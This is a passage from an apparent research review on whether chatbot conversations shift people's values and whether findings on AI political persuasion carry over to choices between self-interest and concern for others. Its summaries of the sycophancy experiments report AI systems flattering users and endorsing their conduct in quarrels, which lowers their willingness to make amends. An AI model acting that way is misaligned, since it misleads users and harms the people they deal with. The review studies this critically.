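Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, largely because participants' average rating across all items rose while their raw self-transcendence ratings changed little. Participants gave success and standing more importance without reporting much less concern for other people. That could still affect a choice between a promotion and a friend, because the choice depends on which goal matters more to the person at that moment.

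The shift faded within minutes. After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was significant. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose score rose by a further 0.11 points between the second and third measurements. The chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points over the same period, but these groups remained slightly more focused on personal goals than at the start.

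Other chatbot effects last longer. According to the summary by Rahman and colleagues, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that five-minute conversations with a chatbot trying to shift moral judgements changed participants' judgements for two weeks. Neutral conversations had no effect. The two experiments differ in whether the chatbot had a goal and in what the researchers measured. A judgement about a particular moral question may last because people remember the conclusion they reached, whereas a change in priorities may depend on what they have just been thinking about.

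It isn't clear why the shift was towards personal focus. Rahman and colleagues point to audits that found commercial models close in outlook to Western, educated and affluent populations, which tend to emphasise autonomy and achievement. But in the 2023 and 2024 audits described earlier, models tended to endorse universalism and benevolence and to reject power and achievement. If users simply absorbed the values that models express on questionnaires, they would have shifted in the opposite direction. The models may have changed since then, or they may express different values on a questionnaire than in a conversation about someone's career. The researchers compared the wording of the conversations with participants' advice, but did not report how often each chatbot raised success, independence or care.

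Time spent on the dilemma is another possible cause. The chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group did. The experiment shows that the whole activity, including the extra time and effort, changed people's priorities, but it can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of thinking about the conflict for longer.

Participants' opinions of the chatbot were also a poor indication of its influence. They rated all three chatbots favourably on trust, intelligence, likeability and answer quality. Together, these ratings explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far people's priorities moved, which was not statistically significant. Experiments that measure trust or liking, as many tests of value match do, could therefore miss this kind of change.

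### What a narrower measure would have recorded

The results of Rahman and colleagues make it possible to calculate what an experimenter with a single measure would have found. They summarised each group's average change by its direction and size on Schwartz's circle, using the same positions in degrees as before. The calculation starts from two components:

*a = (change in openness − change in conservation)/2*

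*b = (change in self-transcendence − change in self-enhancement)/2*

The size of the change is √(*a*² + *b*²), and the direction is the angle at which the point (*a*, *b*) lies. For the ChatGPT group, the change from the first to the second measurement had a size of 0.412 and a direction of 300°, between self-enhancement at 270° and the middle of personal focus at 315°. A measure that points in direction φ would pick up only part of it:

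*recorded change = 0.412·cos(300° − φ)*

The table gives the results for four measures. It also subtracts the control group's change, which had a size of 0.150 and a direction of 17°, because only the difference between the groups is an effect of the conversation. All figures use the half-differences in the formulas above, so subtracting the raw conservation score from the raw openness score would give numbers twice as large.

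| What the experimenter measures | Direction | ChatGPT group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change against conservation | 0° | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Liberal against conservative | 45° (assumed) | −0.11 | +0.13 | −0.24 |
| Self-enhancement against self-transcendence | 270° | +0.36 | −0.04 | +0.40 |
| Personal against social focus | 315° | +0.40 | +0.07 | +0.33 |

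The largest component of the change in the ChatGPT group was a move of 0.36 towards self-enhancement. An experimenter who measured only openness would not identify this move. They would record a change of +0.21, about half the size of the full change, and would probably conclude that the conversation had little or no effect, because most of that +0.21 also occurred in the control group. An experimenter who used only a left–right measure would not identify it either, and would record −0.11, a small move in the conservative direction.

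The 45° angle for the liberal side is an assumption based on roughly where American opinions fall among the ten values. With the Italian estimate of 62°, the change in the ChatGPT group would be −0.22. If politics divided people only over tradition and independence, as in Israel in 1988, the liberal side would lie at 0° and the same change would count as a liberal move of 0.21. The sign switches at 30°, so two teams could study the same effect in different countries, use equally good left–right scales and report opposite results.

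The direction of the change is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 280° to 326° for the ChatGPT group. If the liberal side is at 45° and the size of the change is held at 0.412, the left–right component ranges from −0.24 to +0.08 across that interval, while the self-enhancement component stays positive, between 0.23 and 0.41. The evidence for a move towards self-enhancement is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular political effect.

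These figures describe values. Rahman and colleagues did not measure political opinions, so the figures do not show that ten minutes with ChatGPT makes people vote for conservative parties. Basic values account for only part of how people vote, and a shift that fades by the next task may not affect their views on taxes or immigration at all. The projection shows how the change would register on a political scale that relies on values.

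### One kind of dilemma and four groups of values

The questionnaire covered both axes, but Rahman and colleagues chose all three dilemmas because they set personal against social focus. In one, someone considers a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner prefers their current city. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who pays half the household's rent and cares for a younger sibling has signed a tenancy agreement for a home two hours away.

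The material in this experiment also tests one contrast, which lies at 315°. The changes in the three chatbot groups lie within 25° of it. A conversation with a chatbot might generally move people towards self-interest. It might also strengthen whichever side of a dilemma is easier to discuss in practical terms, which could be the personal side in these dilemmas. The control group read about the same conflicts and moved in a different direction, so the subject alone doesn't explain the result. But this comparison doesn't show what a conversation about a different conflict would do.

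A dilemma at 45° would be a useful test. People might, for example, have to choose between a secure, prestigious post and work with refugees in an unfamiliar country, so that openness and self-transcendence support one option and conservation and self-enhancement the other. If chatbots still moved people towards self-enhancement, the cause would more likely be the chatbots or conversation itself. If the direction changed with the dilemma, the finding would be specific to the conflict that people had discussed.

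Rahman and colleagues argue that the shift was not tied to one dilemma, because they varied the order of the dilemmas and adjusted for differences between them. These steps prevent differences in difficulty or topic from distorting the comparison with the control group, but they do not show that the shift occurred with every dilemma. Only about 17 people in each chatbot group discussed each dilemma, and a strong effect in conversations about the better-paid job could account for much of the average shift. Participants were also advising strangers. Someone deciding about their own promotion has more at stake and might be harder to influence or more willing to accept a reason to take it.

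The researchers also report that a rotation around the value circle accounts for at least 99% of the change in each chatbot group, meaning that the four groups of values moved together, with one side of the circle gaining importance and the opposite side losing it. It is easy to read too much into this figure because it describes only four scores. Once the scores are centred, the only change a rotation can't account for is one in which both ends of one axis rise and both ends of the other fall. Even random changes would typically give a rotation share well above half, and the control group's share was 75%. The 99% is good evidence that this other pattern was nearly absent from the average change.

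The result does not show that all ten values followed the circle. Nine of the ten centred scores can vary independently, and a rotation describes only two of the possible patterns among them. The experiment could not examine the rest reliably, because each questionnaire had only one item for each of the 19 narrower values in the later version of the theory, and the researchers did not analyse those values separately. Self-enhancement combines achievement with power, so a participant who became keener to do well at work and one who became keener to control other people would both count as having moved in the same direction.

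## Which conclusions fail to carry over to conflicts between self-interest and concern for others

Political experiments with AI invite five conclusions that sound as if they hold for values of any kind:

1. An AI system that takes a position changes people's minds.
2. It does so about equally well whichever side it takes.
3. People favour a system that shares their values.
4. Knowing which group someone belongs to helps to predict whether the system will move them.
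5. A model can take on either side equally well.

Some of these conclusions are weak even in politics. Only the conclusion about changing minds clearly carries over to a user choosing between a promotion and a friend.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on giving money away, lying for money and making up after a quarrel. The researchers did not design them to test Schwartz's theory, so treating them as conflicts between self-enhancement and self-transcendence is an interpretation. It fits donations well, because each penny goes either to the participant or to someone in need. It fits lying less well, because the lie takes money from a research budget rather than from someone in need, and people may also tell the truth out of respect for rules, which falls under conformity in Schwartz's theory.

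### Changing what people do

Most political persuasion experiments measure ratings, which participants can change without giving anything up. Helping someone usually means giving up money, time or pride, so a chatbot that shifts opinions might fail to shift behaviour. But if AI systems persuade mainly by supplying many apparent facts, as the British experiments on 707 political issues suggest, the method should work on any subject with facts to supply.

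Talking to an AI can increase charitable donations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 of them talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 to one of 18 professional fundraisers and 341 to a chatbot about an unrelated subject. The researchers had instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence on average (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), compared with 6.6 pence for the professionals, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

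A second study of donations shows that a language model can write a good appeal, but not that its appeals make people more generous. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short posts from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Posts by a language model received 14.2% of the bonus each and posts by academically trained writers 12.7%. In a repeat with paid lay writers, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Because every participant read six appeals at once, a better post could have taken its extra money from the other charities rather than from the participant. The experiments also lacked a control group that saw no appeal.

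AI advice can also make people more selfish. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Higher reports earned more, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six, although only one in ten participants, chosen at random, received this money. Honest reports would average 3.5. Without advice, the average was 3.98, so some people lied. Among participants who first read a short text in favour of lying, written by GPT-J (a small language model by today's standards), the average was 4.59, which is about 30 pence more per person. The advice worked just as well when participants knew that an AI had written it.

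In a third kind of experiment, helping mostly requires people to give up some pride. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel from the point of view of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or did not. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Compared with the critical AI, the sycophantic one lowered people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.34 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.49 points in the second.

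Both groups received AI advice, so the difference could come from a flattering AI that discourages apologies, a critical AI that encourages them, or both. In each case, the AI's stance affected how people intended to treat someone else. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which may help explain the effect.

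In these studies, AI systems changed people's donations, reports that earned them money, and intentions to make amends. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so there is strong evidence that the basic conclusion carries over to conflicts between self-interest and concern for others, where an AI system that takes a position can also influence people. The evidence covers small sums and stated intentions, but not decisions about a job.

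The size of the effect does not carry over. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations did less to produce real political action. Researchers therefore can't use an effect on political ratings, such as the 13.9 points in their first two experiments, to predict how the same model would affect donations. The effects may also differ in how long they last. After a median of ten months, 1.9 of the 12.9 points of the effect on political attitudes remained. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about giving.

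In the American experiment on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, models moved opinions when researchers told them to argue a side, but had almost no effect when they behaved naturally. This second result may not carry over to conflicts between self-interest and concern for others either. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading commercial models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did, and that their own sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as such models do. A company may therefore influence its users' quarrels without instructing a model to promote anything. This is an inference from two experiments that measured different outcomes, but it is a good reason not to treat "no effect without instructions" as a general rule.

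### Unequal effects in opposite directions

Political experiments often average over liberal and conservative positions. This is convenient, and it is harmless if both directions work about equally well. The formula for angled contrasts also assumes that they do. There are two reasons to doubt this assumption for self-interest and concern for others.

The first difference is where people start. Most people in the study with three advisors, and all the groups in the experiment with Reddit dilemmas, already gave more weight to others than to themselves. Behaviour can show a similar imbalance when little money is at stake. In the second experiment by Caffier and colleagues, people gave away 71% of their ten-cent bonus on average. An argument for giving could therefore raise the average by at most 29 percentage points, while an argument for keeping the money could lower it by up to 71. In politics,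 by contrast, a researcher who recruits equal numbers from two parties starts with opinions on both sides.

The second reason is social approval. Liberals and conservatives can each expect approval from their own side, but few people expect praise for choosing a promotion over a friend in need. Leib and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how appropriate and how common it was to report a higher number than they had rolled. Among participants who knew who had written their advice, those who had read advice in favour of honesty rated lying at 26 for appropriateness and 67 for commonness, while those who had read advice in favour of lying rated it at 34 and 76. Both groups thus saw lying as common but inappropriate.

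Because of that gap, someone who already wants to do what others approve of gains little from being told to, while someone tempted by the money can use the advice as an excuse. Leib and colleagues argue that advice to break a rule can let people profit without damaging their moral self-image. Their data partly fit this account. Participants who had read the dishonest advice rated lying as more justifiable (41 against 28). Adjusting for perceived norms, justifiability and responsibility reduced the estimated effect of the dishonest advice from 0.59 points to 0.40. But participants gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so some of them may have been defending a lie they had already told.

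The experiment also tested both directions with the same task and model, which makes it the most direct evidence on this question. The table covers participants who were not told whether a person or an AI had written the advice.

| Advice | Average report | Reports of a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| AI, in favour of honesty | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Human, in favour of honesty | 3.92 | 19.3% |
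| AI, in favour of lying | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Human, in favour of lying | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.50 | 16.7% |

Advice in favour of lying increased lying, whoever had written it. Advice in favour of honesty left reports almost unchanged.

This result is harder to interpret because the average report without advice was only 0.48 points above the honest value but 2.02 points below the maximum. The dishonest AI advice raised the average by about 30% of the distance to the maximum. The honest advice could have lowered it by at most 0.48 points, and the 95% interval for its effect includes a reduction of 0.275, which would have removed more than half of the lying. The dishonest advice clearly had the larger effect in points, but the two might have worked equally well as a share of the change that was possible. A larger experiment, or one with more lying to begin with,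 could test whether they did.

In the donation experiment, Claude raised giving substantially, which is evidence against the conclusion that AI can only make people more selfish. The experiment used a ten-minute conversation rather than a paragraph of text, and a far more capable model than GPT-J. No participant heard an argument for keeping the money, so the experiment can't show whether such an argument would have had a larger effect. The sycophancy experiments can't settle this either, because they had no group without AI advice from which to measure shifts in each direction.

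Researchers therefore should not carry over the assumption of equal effects without testing it. Moderate evidence, mainly from one experiment with an old model, suggests that the effects are unequal. It is still unclear which direction is easier, and the answer may depend on the task. Researchers could test this by giving people a sum of money and randomly assigning them to an AI that argues for keeping it, an AI that argues for giving it away, or a control group that talks about something else. The sum should be large enough that people initially give away about half.

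Social approval also affects measurement. People who become more self-interested after a conversation may not admit it on a questionnaire, but a private die roll lets them act on it. The same AI system could then seem harmless in a survey but harmful when researchers measure behaviour. Political surveys have a related problem when one side's views are unpopular, but the direction of that error depends on the audience, whereas people probably understate their self-interest nearly everywhere. This, too, is an inference, because none of these experiments measured the same change both in private and in public.

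### Why a match may not earn trust

It is uncertain whether people favour an AI that shares their values, even in politics, where matching values made little difference to persuasion. If a good experiment found that liberals trust a liberal chatbot more and conservatives a conservative one, the result would probably extend to people who value helping others, but it might not extend to people who value power.

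Two people who both value equality want fairness for everyone, so each gains when the other succeeds, but two people who both value power are rivals because each wants control for themselves. Valuing achievement can also make people rivals, so this problem applies to self-enhancement in particular. An ambitious manager, for example, may want an adviser who helps with that ambition but is not equally ambitious.

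An AI system can match a self-interested user either by presenting itself as pursuing its own success or by putting the user's success first. In political experiments the two coincide, since a chatbot and a user who both favour lower taxes support the same policy. An experimenter who instructs a chatbot to value power and to advise users who also value it would get the first kind of match. Users' trust depends partly on whether an adviser seems to wish them well, and a chatbot that openly seeks power gives them little reason to think it does.

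There is no good direct test with human users, but a simulation gives some support. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025), pairs of AI agents, each prompted with one of Schwartz's ten values, talked about hobbies or chose a home together, then rated how much they trusted each other on a scale of 1 to 5. In the English conversations about housing, trust averaged 4.5 between agents with the same value and 2.1 between agents with the least similar values. In the Japanese ones, the averages were much closer, at 4.2 and 3.4.

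Agents with self-transcendence or conservation values tended to reach higher mutual trust than the rest. Those with self-enhancement or openness values had difficulty building trust, especially with partners whose values differed from their own. Similarity therefore helped, but trust also depended on which values the agents held. The average of 4.5 for identical pairs is a poor guide to any particular pair, because nine pairs with a trust score of 4.9 and one pair of power-seekers at 1.0 would have about the same average.

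These agents are language models, and their ratings may reflect the associations that words such as "power" and "benevolence" have in their training text. Sakamoto and colleagues present the pattern as something to test with people, so it supports the argument about rivalry only as a hypothesis.

Research on robots shows that results on value match can depend on the values chosen. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person searching a series of buildings for threats. A robot recommended either entering quickly or first sending in an armoured robot, which was safer but slower. The person and the robot could weigh the person's health and saving time differently. A mismatch lowered trust when threats were common but had little effect when threats were rare. In a follow-up with human participants under high risk, people trusted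 the robot more when it learned their weights during the task, provided it did not already have a good estimate of them.

The robot and the person do not compete over health or time, because both are costs to the person that the robot is meant to reduce. The simulation also assumed part of the answer, because simulated people gained trust whenever the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative by their own weights. The model did not represent whether the robot was meant to benefit them. The study therefore suggests that an adviser to a self-interested user should know the user's goals, but it does not suggest that the adviser should have similar goals of its own.

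In one exception from the same simulation, the person and robot were both extremely cautious and their weights agreed, but trust stayed low. The robot planned for the best average result, while the person judged each recommendation by its outcome. After several buildings without a threat, the robot's cautious advice seemed excessive. People can therefore lose trust in an adviser that shares their values if its good advice often looks bad afterwards, which may well happen with advice to invest in a friendship.

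Evidence from human conversations is more favourable to value similarity. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) analysed a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They used a language model to label each comment with values from Schwartz's list of 19. Successful persuaders had values closer to the original poster's from the start, and the two sides' expressed values moved closer together during successful conversations.

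The forum data concern persuasion by people, not trust in an AI, and no one assigned values at random. Persuasion might partly cause the growing similarity, since someone who has just changed their mind is likely to agree with the other person's reasons too. The measure also averages over all the values that both sides expressed, so a strong benefit from both valuing universalism could hide a small or negative effect of both valuing power.

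The clearest human evidence suggests that users respond to an AI's apparent loyalty rather than to shared values. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic AI more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its answers about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The experiments involved conflicts in which the user had a personal interest in being right. The AI took the user's side without claiming to want success or status of its own. If users respond to this loyalty, an experimenter could raise a self-interested user's trust without giving the chatbot any self-interested value, and might then mistake the effect of loyalty for the effect of a shared value.

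On present evidence, the claim that shared values raise trust may carry over to users who put others first, but it is unsafe to assume that it does for users who put themselves first. Confidence in the second point is low because it rests on an argument about rivalry and one simulation. An experiment could test it by comparing ambitious users' trust in two advisors, one that describes its own drive to win and one whose only ambition is to help the user win. If ambitious users trusted both equally, the argument about rivalry would be wrong.

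### No party of self-enhancers

Political experiments usually recruit people by party. In the experiment on covenant marriage, party did little to predict who would change their view, but it gave the researchers two groups of about equal size to compare. No comparable groups exist for self-interest and concern for others, because people don't register by these values and recruitment services don't list them. Political labels are a poor substitute. In the two donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues, political ideology correlated at only 0.08 and 0.06 with the amount people gave, with those on the right giving slightly more. Religiosity correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.20 and 0.17. Squaring these correlations shows that ideology accounts for at most 0.6% of the variation in giving and religiosity for at most 4%. The correlations also concern only how much people give, and people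 who give a lot are not necessarily easy to persuade.

The same experiments tested whether tailoring posts to the reader helps. Matched posts were written for someone of the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and mismatched posts for someone with the opposite traits. In the first experiment, matched posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, each matched post received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for each generic post and 11.0% for each mismatched one. Because all four traits changed together, it isn't possible to tell which mattered, or whether people responded to an appeal to their values or just to the familiar tone.

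Other studies find that people's traits matter less than one might expect. Cheng and colleagues found that accounting for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI barely changed the effect of sycophancy. In their experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by 14 political, demographic and psychological traits. Only two, initial attitude and knowledge of the issue, clearly changed how far AI outperformed human persuaders. Neither study sorted people by whether they put success or other people first, so neither rules out that this ranking matters.

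To find out, an experimenter has to measure values and form the groups afterwards, and the groups will be very uneven. The study with three advisors had 107 participants who put self-transcendence first and at most 14 who put self-enhancement first. The statistical cost follows from the usual formula for comparing two averages. If responses vary equally in both groups, the standard error of the difference is

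*standard error = σ·√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of responses and *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the groups. With 107 and 14 people, this comes to 0.284*σ*. Two equal halves of the same sample would give 0.182*σ*. The small group is responsible for nearly all the loss, and adding people to the large one hardly helps. Even with a million people who put others first, 14 self-enhancers would leave a standard error of 0.267*σ*.

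If the smaller group makes up a share *p* of the sample, an uneven study needs more participants than an evenly split one by a factor of

*1/(4p(1 − p))*

With *p* = 14/121, the factor is 2.44. An experimenter with this uneven split would need about 296 people to match the precision of 121 people in equal halves, and a study the size of the one on covenant marriage would have to grow from 299 people to about 730. With 121 people in equal halves, a conventional test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.51 standard deviations. If the same people were split into groups of 107 and 14, the difference would have to be about 0.80 standard deviations for the test to have the same chance of detecting it.

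Measurement errors make matters worse when one group is much smaller than the other, because even a low error rate in the large group can put many people in the small group by mistake. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 people put self-enhancement first and that a questionnaire classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would correctly label 95 of the 100 self-enhancers, but it would also label 45 of the other 900 people as self-enhancers. Almost a third of the people with that label would be mislabelled. If the two groups had 500 people each, only 5% of the people with either label would be mislabelled. The short questionnaires used in AI experiments are probably less accurate than this one.

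Dividing the sample at the median always produces equal halves, but it changes the question. If 14 of 121 people put themselves first, the less altruistic half contains those 14 and 46 others who still rank other people's welfare above their own success. A difference between the halves would show that the strength of concern for others matters, but not how people respond when their own success is the higher priority.

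A better solution is to screen people first. At the rate in this sample, an experimenter would have to give the questionnaire to about 520 people to find 60 who put self-enhancement first, but this would still cost much less than running the whole experiment with 520 people. Giving a longer questionnaire to those near the boundary would reduce the errors. The rate will vary between populations. A sample of business founders might need far less screening, though it would differ from a general sample in many other ways.

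The conclusion about groups therefore fails to carry over in practice, and the evidence for this is strong because it follows arithmetically from how uneven the groups are. But the existing experiments included too few people who put themselves first to show whether such people respond differently to AI advice.

### Where models start on the second axis

An experimenter can tell a model to be liberal or conservative and get a recognisable version of either, even though many models lean left by default. Most published measurements show that models also favour one side by default when self-interest conflicts with concern for others. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models on replies to everyday questions from chatbot users, advice columns and Reddit. The researchers first asked people how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, then kept the replies whose ratings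 correlated with a value on the 21-item portrait questionnaire. A reply therefore counts as expressing power if people who value power tend to agree with it.

The models then rated the same replies. Most models agreed more with replies linked to benevolence, security and self-direction, and less with those linked to power, achievement and tradition. Universalism was close to neutral. On the second axis, the models therefore leaned towards benevolence in particular rather than self-transcendence as a whole.

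Results from ordinary questionnaires agree only partly. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 a 40-item portrait questionnaire. All three rated self-transcendence items clearly higher than openness items, and the odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as great. Lower ratings for self-enhancement were statistically clear only for DeepSeek. Its explanations attributed the low ratings to an AI's lack of personal ambition, so they may reflect how the model describes its role more than what it would advise a user to do, such as whether to take a promotion.

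Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and a more recent analysis seems to contradict them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares leading models with five typical human profiles and finds that most are nearest to one with high stimulation, power and self-direction. A model could be nearest to this profile without rating power highly, for example if it rated self-direction very highly and differed more from the other four profiles. The paper also places this profile outside the natural range of human values. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that today's models still have the lean that Han and Segerer measured.

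A model's choices may be a better guide to its preferences than its self-description. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) groups the values at stake in real Reddit dilemmas into four broad categories and uses these to study models' preferences. One category, achievement and impact, closely resembles self-enhancement, and another, benevolence and connection, resembles self-transcendence. An experimenter can give such dilemmas to a supposedly neutral chatbot and check which option it recommends before using it as a control.

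The available test suggests that models are easier to push towards power than towards benevolence, even though they lean towards benevolence. When Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to prioritise particular values, the prompts for universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction each raised the intended value more than any other value. The prompt for benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 points and security by 1.08. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence, but the model may already have scored so high on benevolence that the prompt could change little.

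If an unprompted chatbot is already closer to one end of a value scale, people can seem more responsive to one kind of advice than the other when they are equally responsive to both. Suppose the scale runs from −2 (success always comes first) to +2 (other people always come first), and the unprompted chatbot is at +1. Prompting it to the caring end moves it one point, while prompting it to the ambitious end moves it three. If people's responses are proportional to the distance, the ambitious chatbot will have three times the effect of the caring one. An experimenter who compares each with the unprompted chatbot might conclude that people give in to selfish advice more readily, although the whole difference comes from the chatbot's starting point.

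Writing convincing advice for a given value is also harder than it seems. Han and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for replies that each expressed a particular value, but only 11.25% of the replies matched the intended value by their measure. By contrast, annotators in the study with three advisors nearly always identified the intended value. The two checks measure different things, since readers may recognise that a reply appeals to benevolence even if people who value benevolence disagree with it. For an experiment on value match, agreement matters at least as much as recognition, because participants have to feel that the advisor shares their priorities.

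Political prompts have these problems too. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to take on left-wing and right-wing personas, the left-wing persona scored 0.74 points higher on hedonism and 0.39 higher on stimulation. The corresponding differences between real people in the European Social Survey were 0.03 and 0.07. Liberal and conservative chatbots may therefore differ far more than real liberals and conservatives in how strongly their answers favour pleasure and excitement, and participants may respond to that difference as well as to the politics.

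The claim that a model can take on either side equally well does not carry over safely to conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. There is moderate evidence that earlier models started closer to benevolence than to power or achievement, but the evidence about current models is weak. There is little evidence that the self-interested side is harder to induce. Experimenters can manage the problem by measuring where each version of the chatbot ends up between the two sides.

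*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gives AI coding agents a 137-word statement of either self-enhancement or self-transcendence values. Its comparison conditions include a placebo, which describes tastes in colours and sounds, and a single sentence stating that the agent has no inherent values. The two value statements are the same length so that neither side receives more instruction, but they can still move a model by different amounts. The placebo helps to separate the effect of the values from the effect of having any personal description.

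## Whether covering all ten values widens generalisation

If one value contrast is too narrow to support claims about values in general, an experimenter could test all ten of Schwartz's values by building a chatbot to promote each one and measuring its effect on donations, trust or opinions. Whether the extra chatbots are worth building depends on how the effects of different values are related. If a value's effect depends only on its position on Schwartz's circle, two well-placed contrasts are enough to work out the effects of the others. If each value also has an effect of its own, the experimenter has to test each one.

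### If effects follow the circle

Suppose a chatbot that promotes a value changes the amount people donate, and that the size of the change depends only on the value's angle θ. The formula for angled contrasts then works for single values too:

*E(θ) = u·cos θ + w·sin θ*

Here *u* is the effect of promoting openness to change and *w* is the effect of promoting self-transcendence. The ten values are assumed to be evenly spaced, 36° apart. If *u* and *w* are independent and have equal variance across many studies, the effects of any two values correlate at the cosine of the angle between them. The correlation is 0.81 for neighbours, 0.31 for values two steps apart and −1 for opposites.

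The ten-by-ten matrix of these correlations has only two eigenvalues above zero, and both equal 5. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation one independent pattern accounts for, and the eigenvalues add up to ten, the number of values, so two patterns account for all the variation. An experimenter who knew the effects of stimulation and benevolence could therefore calculate the effects of the other eight values without testing them.

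Testing all ten would not improve the estimates of *u* and *w* either. With 1,000 participants, an experimenter could assign 500 to each of two values at right angles or 100 to each of ten. Each of the ten results would be much less precise, but together they would estimate *u* and *w* exactly as precisely as the two larger groups. The one advantage of testing ten values is that the results can show whether the formula is wrong. Two results always fit it perfectly, even if it is false, so checking whether the circle is right requires more than two values. Ten results leave eight chances for the formula to fail.

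However, neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. On an evenly spaced circle, their effects differ by at most 31% as much as the effects of the most strongly opposed pair, so detecting the difference with the same reliability takes more than ten times as many participants.

Questionnaires also have trouble separating neighbouring values. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, analysed the 21-item portrait questionnaire in 20 countries and could distinguish only seven values, after merging universalism with benevolence, tradition with conformity, and power with achievement. Knoppen and Saris (2009) replied in *Do We Have to Combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?* that researchers should keep the values separate, and traced the overlap to particular questionnaire items. If they are right, better items would solve the problem. With the current items,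 an experiment that sorts people into "benevolent" and "universalist" may find little difference between the groups even if one exists.

Two sets of correlations among people offer a rough check on how much a two-pattern account leaves out. The best-fitting wave around an evenly spaced circle accounts for 82% of the variation between the ten values in the religiosity data that Borg and Bardi report, and 81% for the Italian vote in 2001. A wave fitted to ten random numbers would account for about 22% on average, so the circle clearly captures most of the pattern. But it underestimates the correlations for some of the most important values. The wave gives tradition a correlation of 0.17 with religiosity, when the real figure is 0.30, and gives universalism a correlation of 0.17 with a centre-left vote, when the real figure is 0.28. Both samples are too large for chance to explain errors of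 this size, though uneven spacing of the values might explain part of them.

These figures describe who is religious and who votes for the left, and the effects of an AI system's values on people may be either more or less regular than that. But the figures suggest that a researcher who tests two contrasts and calculates the rest would get the broad pattern right but could be badly wrong about a single value.

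### If each value has an effect of its own

The case for covering more values starts from that remaining fifth. Suppose the effect of a value match on trust varies between contrasts with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and the contrasts are unrelated to one another. This variation then adds uncertainty to the estimated average equal to 0.20 divided by the square root of the number of contrasts, or 0.20 points with one contrast, 0.10 with four and 0.06 with ten.

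Less is gained if some contrasts behave alike. With an average correlation *r* between the effects of *k* contrasts, the uncertainty becomes

*0.20·√((1 + (k − 1)·r)/k)*

With *r* = 0.3, ten contrasts leave an uncertainty of 0.12 points, about as much as three unrelated ones would. Adding more would never bring it below 0.11. An experimenter who tests benevolence, universalism and five other forms of kindness has therefore tested a narrower range of values than the number of items suggests.

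The figure of 0.06 is also based on the assumption that the ten contrasts represent a wider set. If the researcher only wants the average for those ten, testing all of them leaves only sampling error.

More contrasts are especially useful for estimating how much effects vary, which is impossible with only one. If four contrasts show a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.11 to 0.75, compared with 0.14 to 0.37 for ten contrasts. These intervals ignore the error in each measured effect, so the real ones would be wider. The amount of variation matters for any claim that matching a user's values always raises trust. If the average gain is 0.30 points, the standard deviation is 0.20 and the effects follow a normal distribution, about 7% of contrasts would lower trust, or three of the 45 possible pairs of values. An experimenter who picked ten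 contrasts at random would have only an even chance of including at least one of these.

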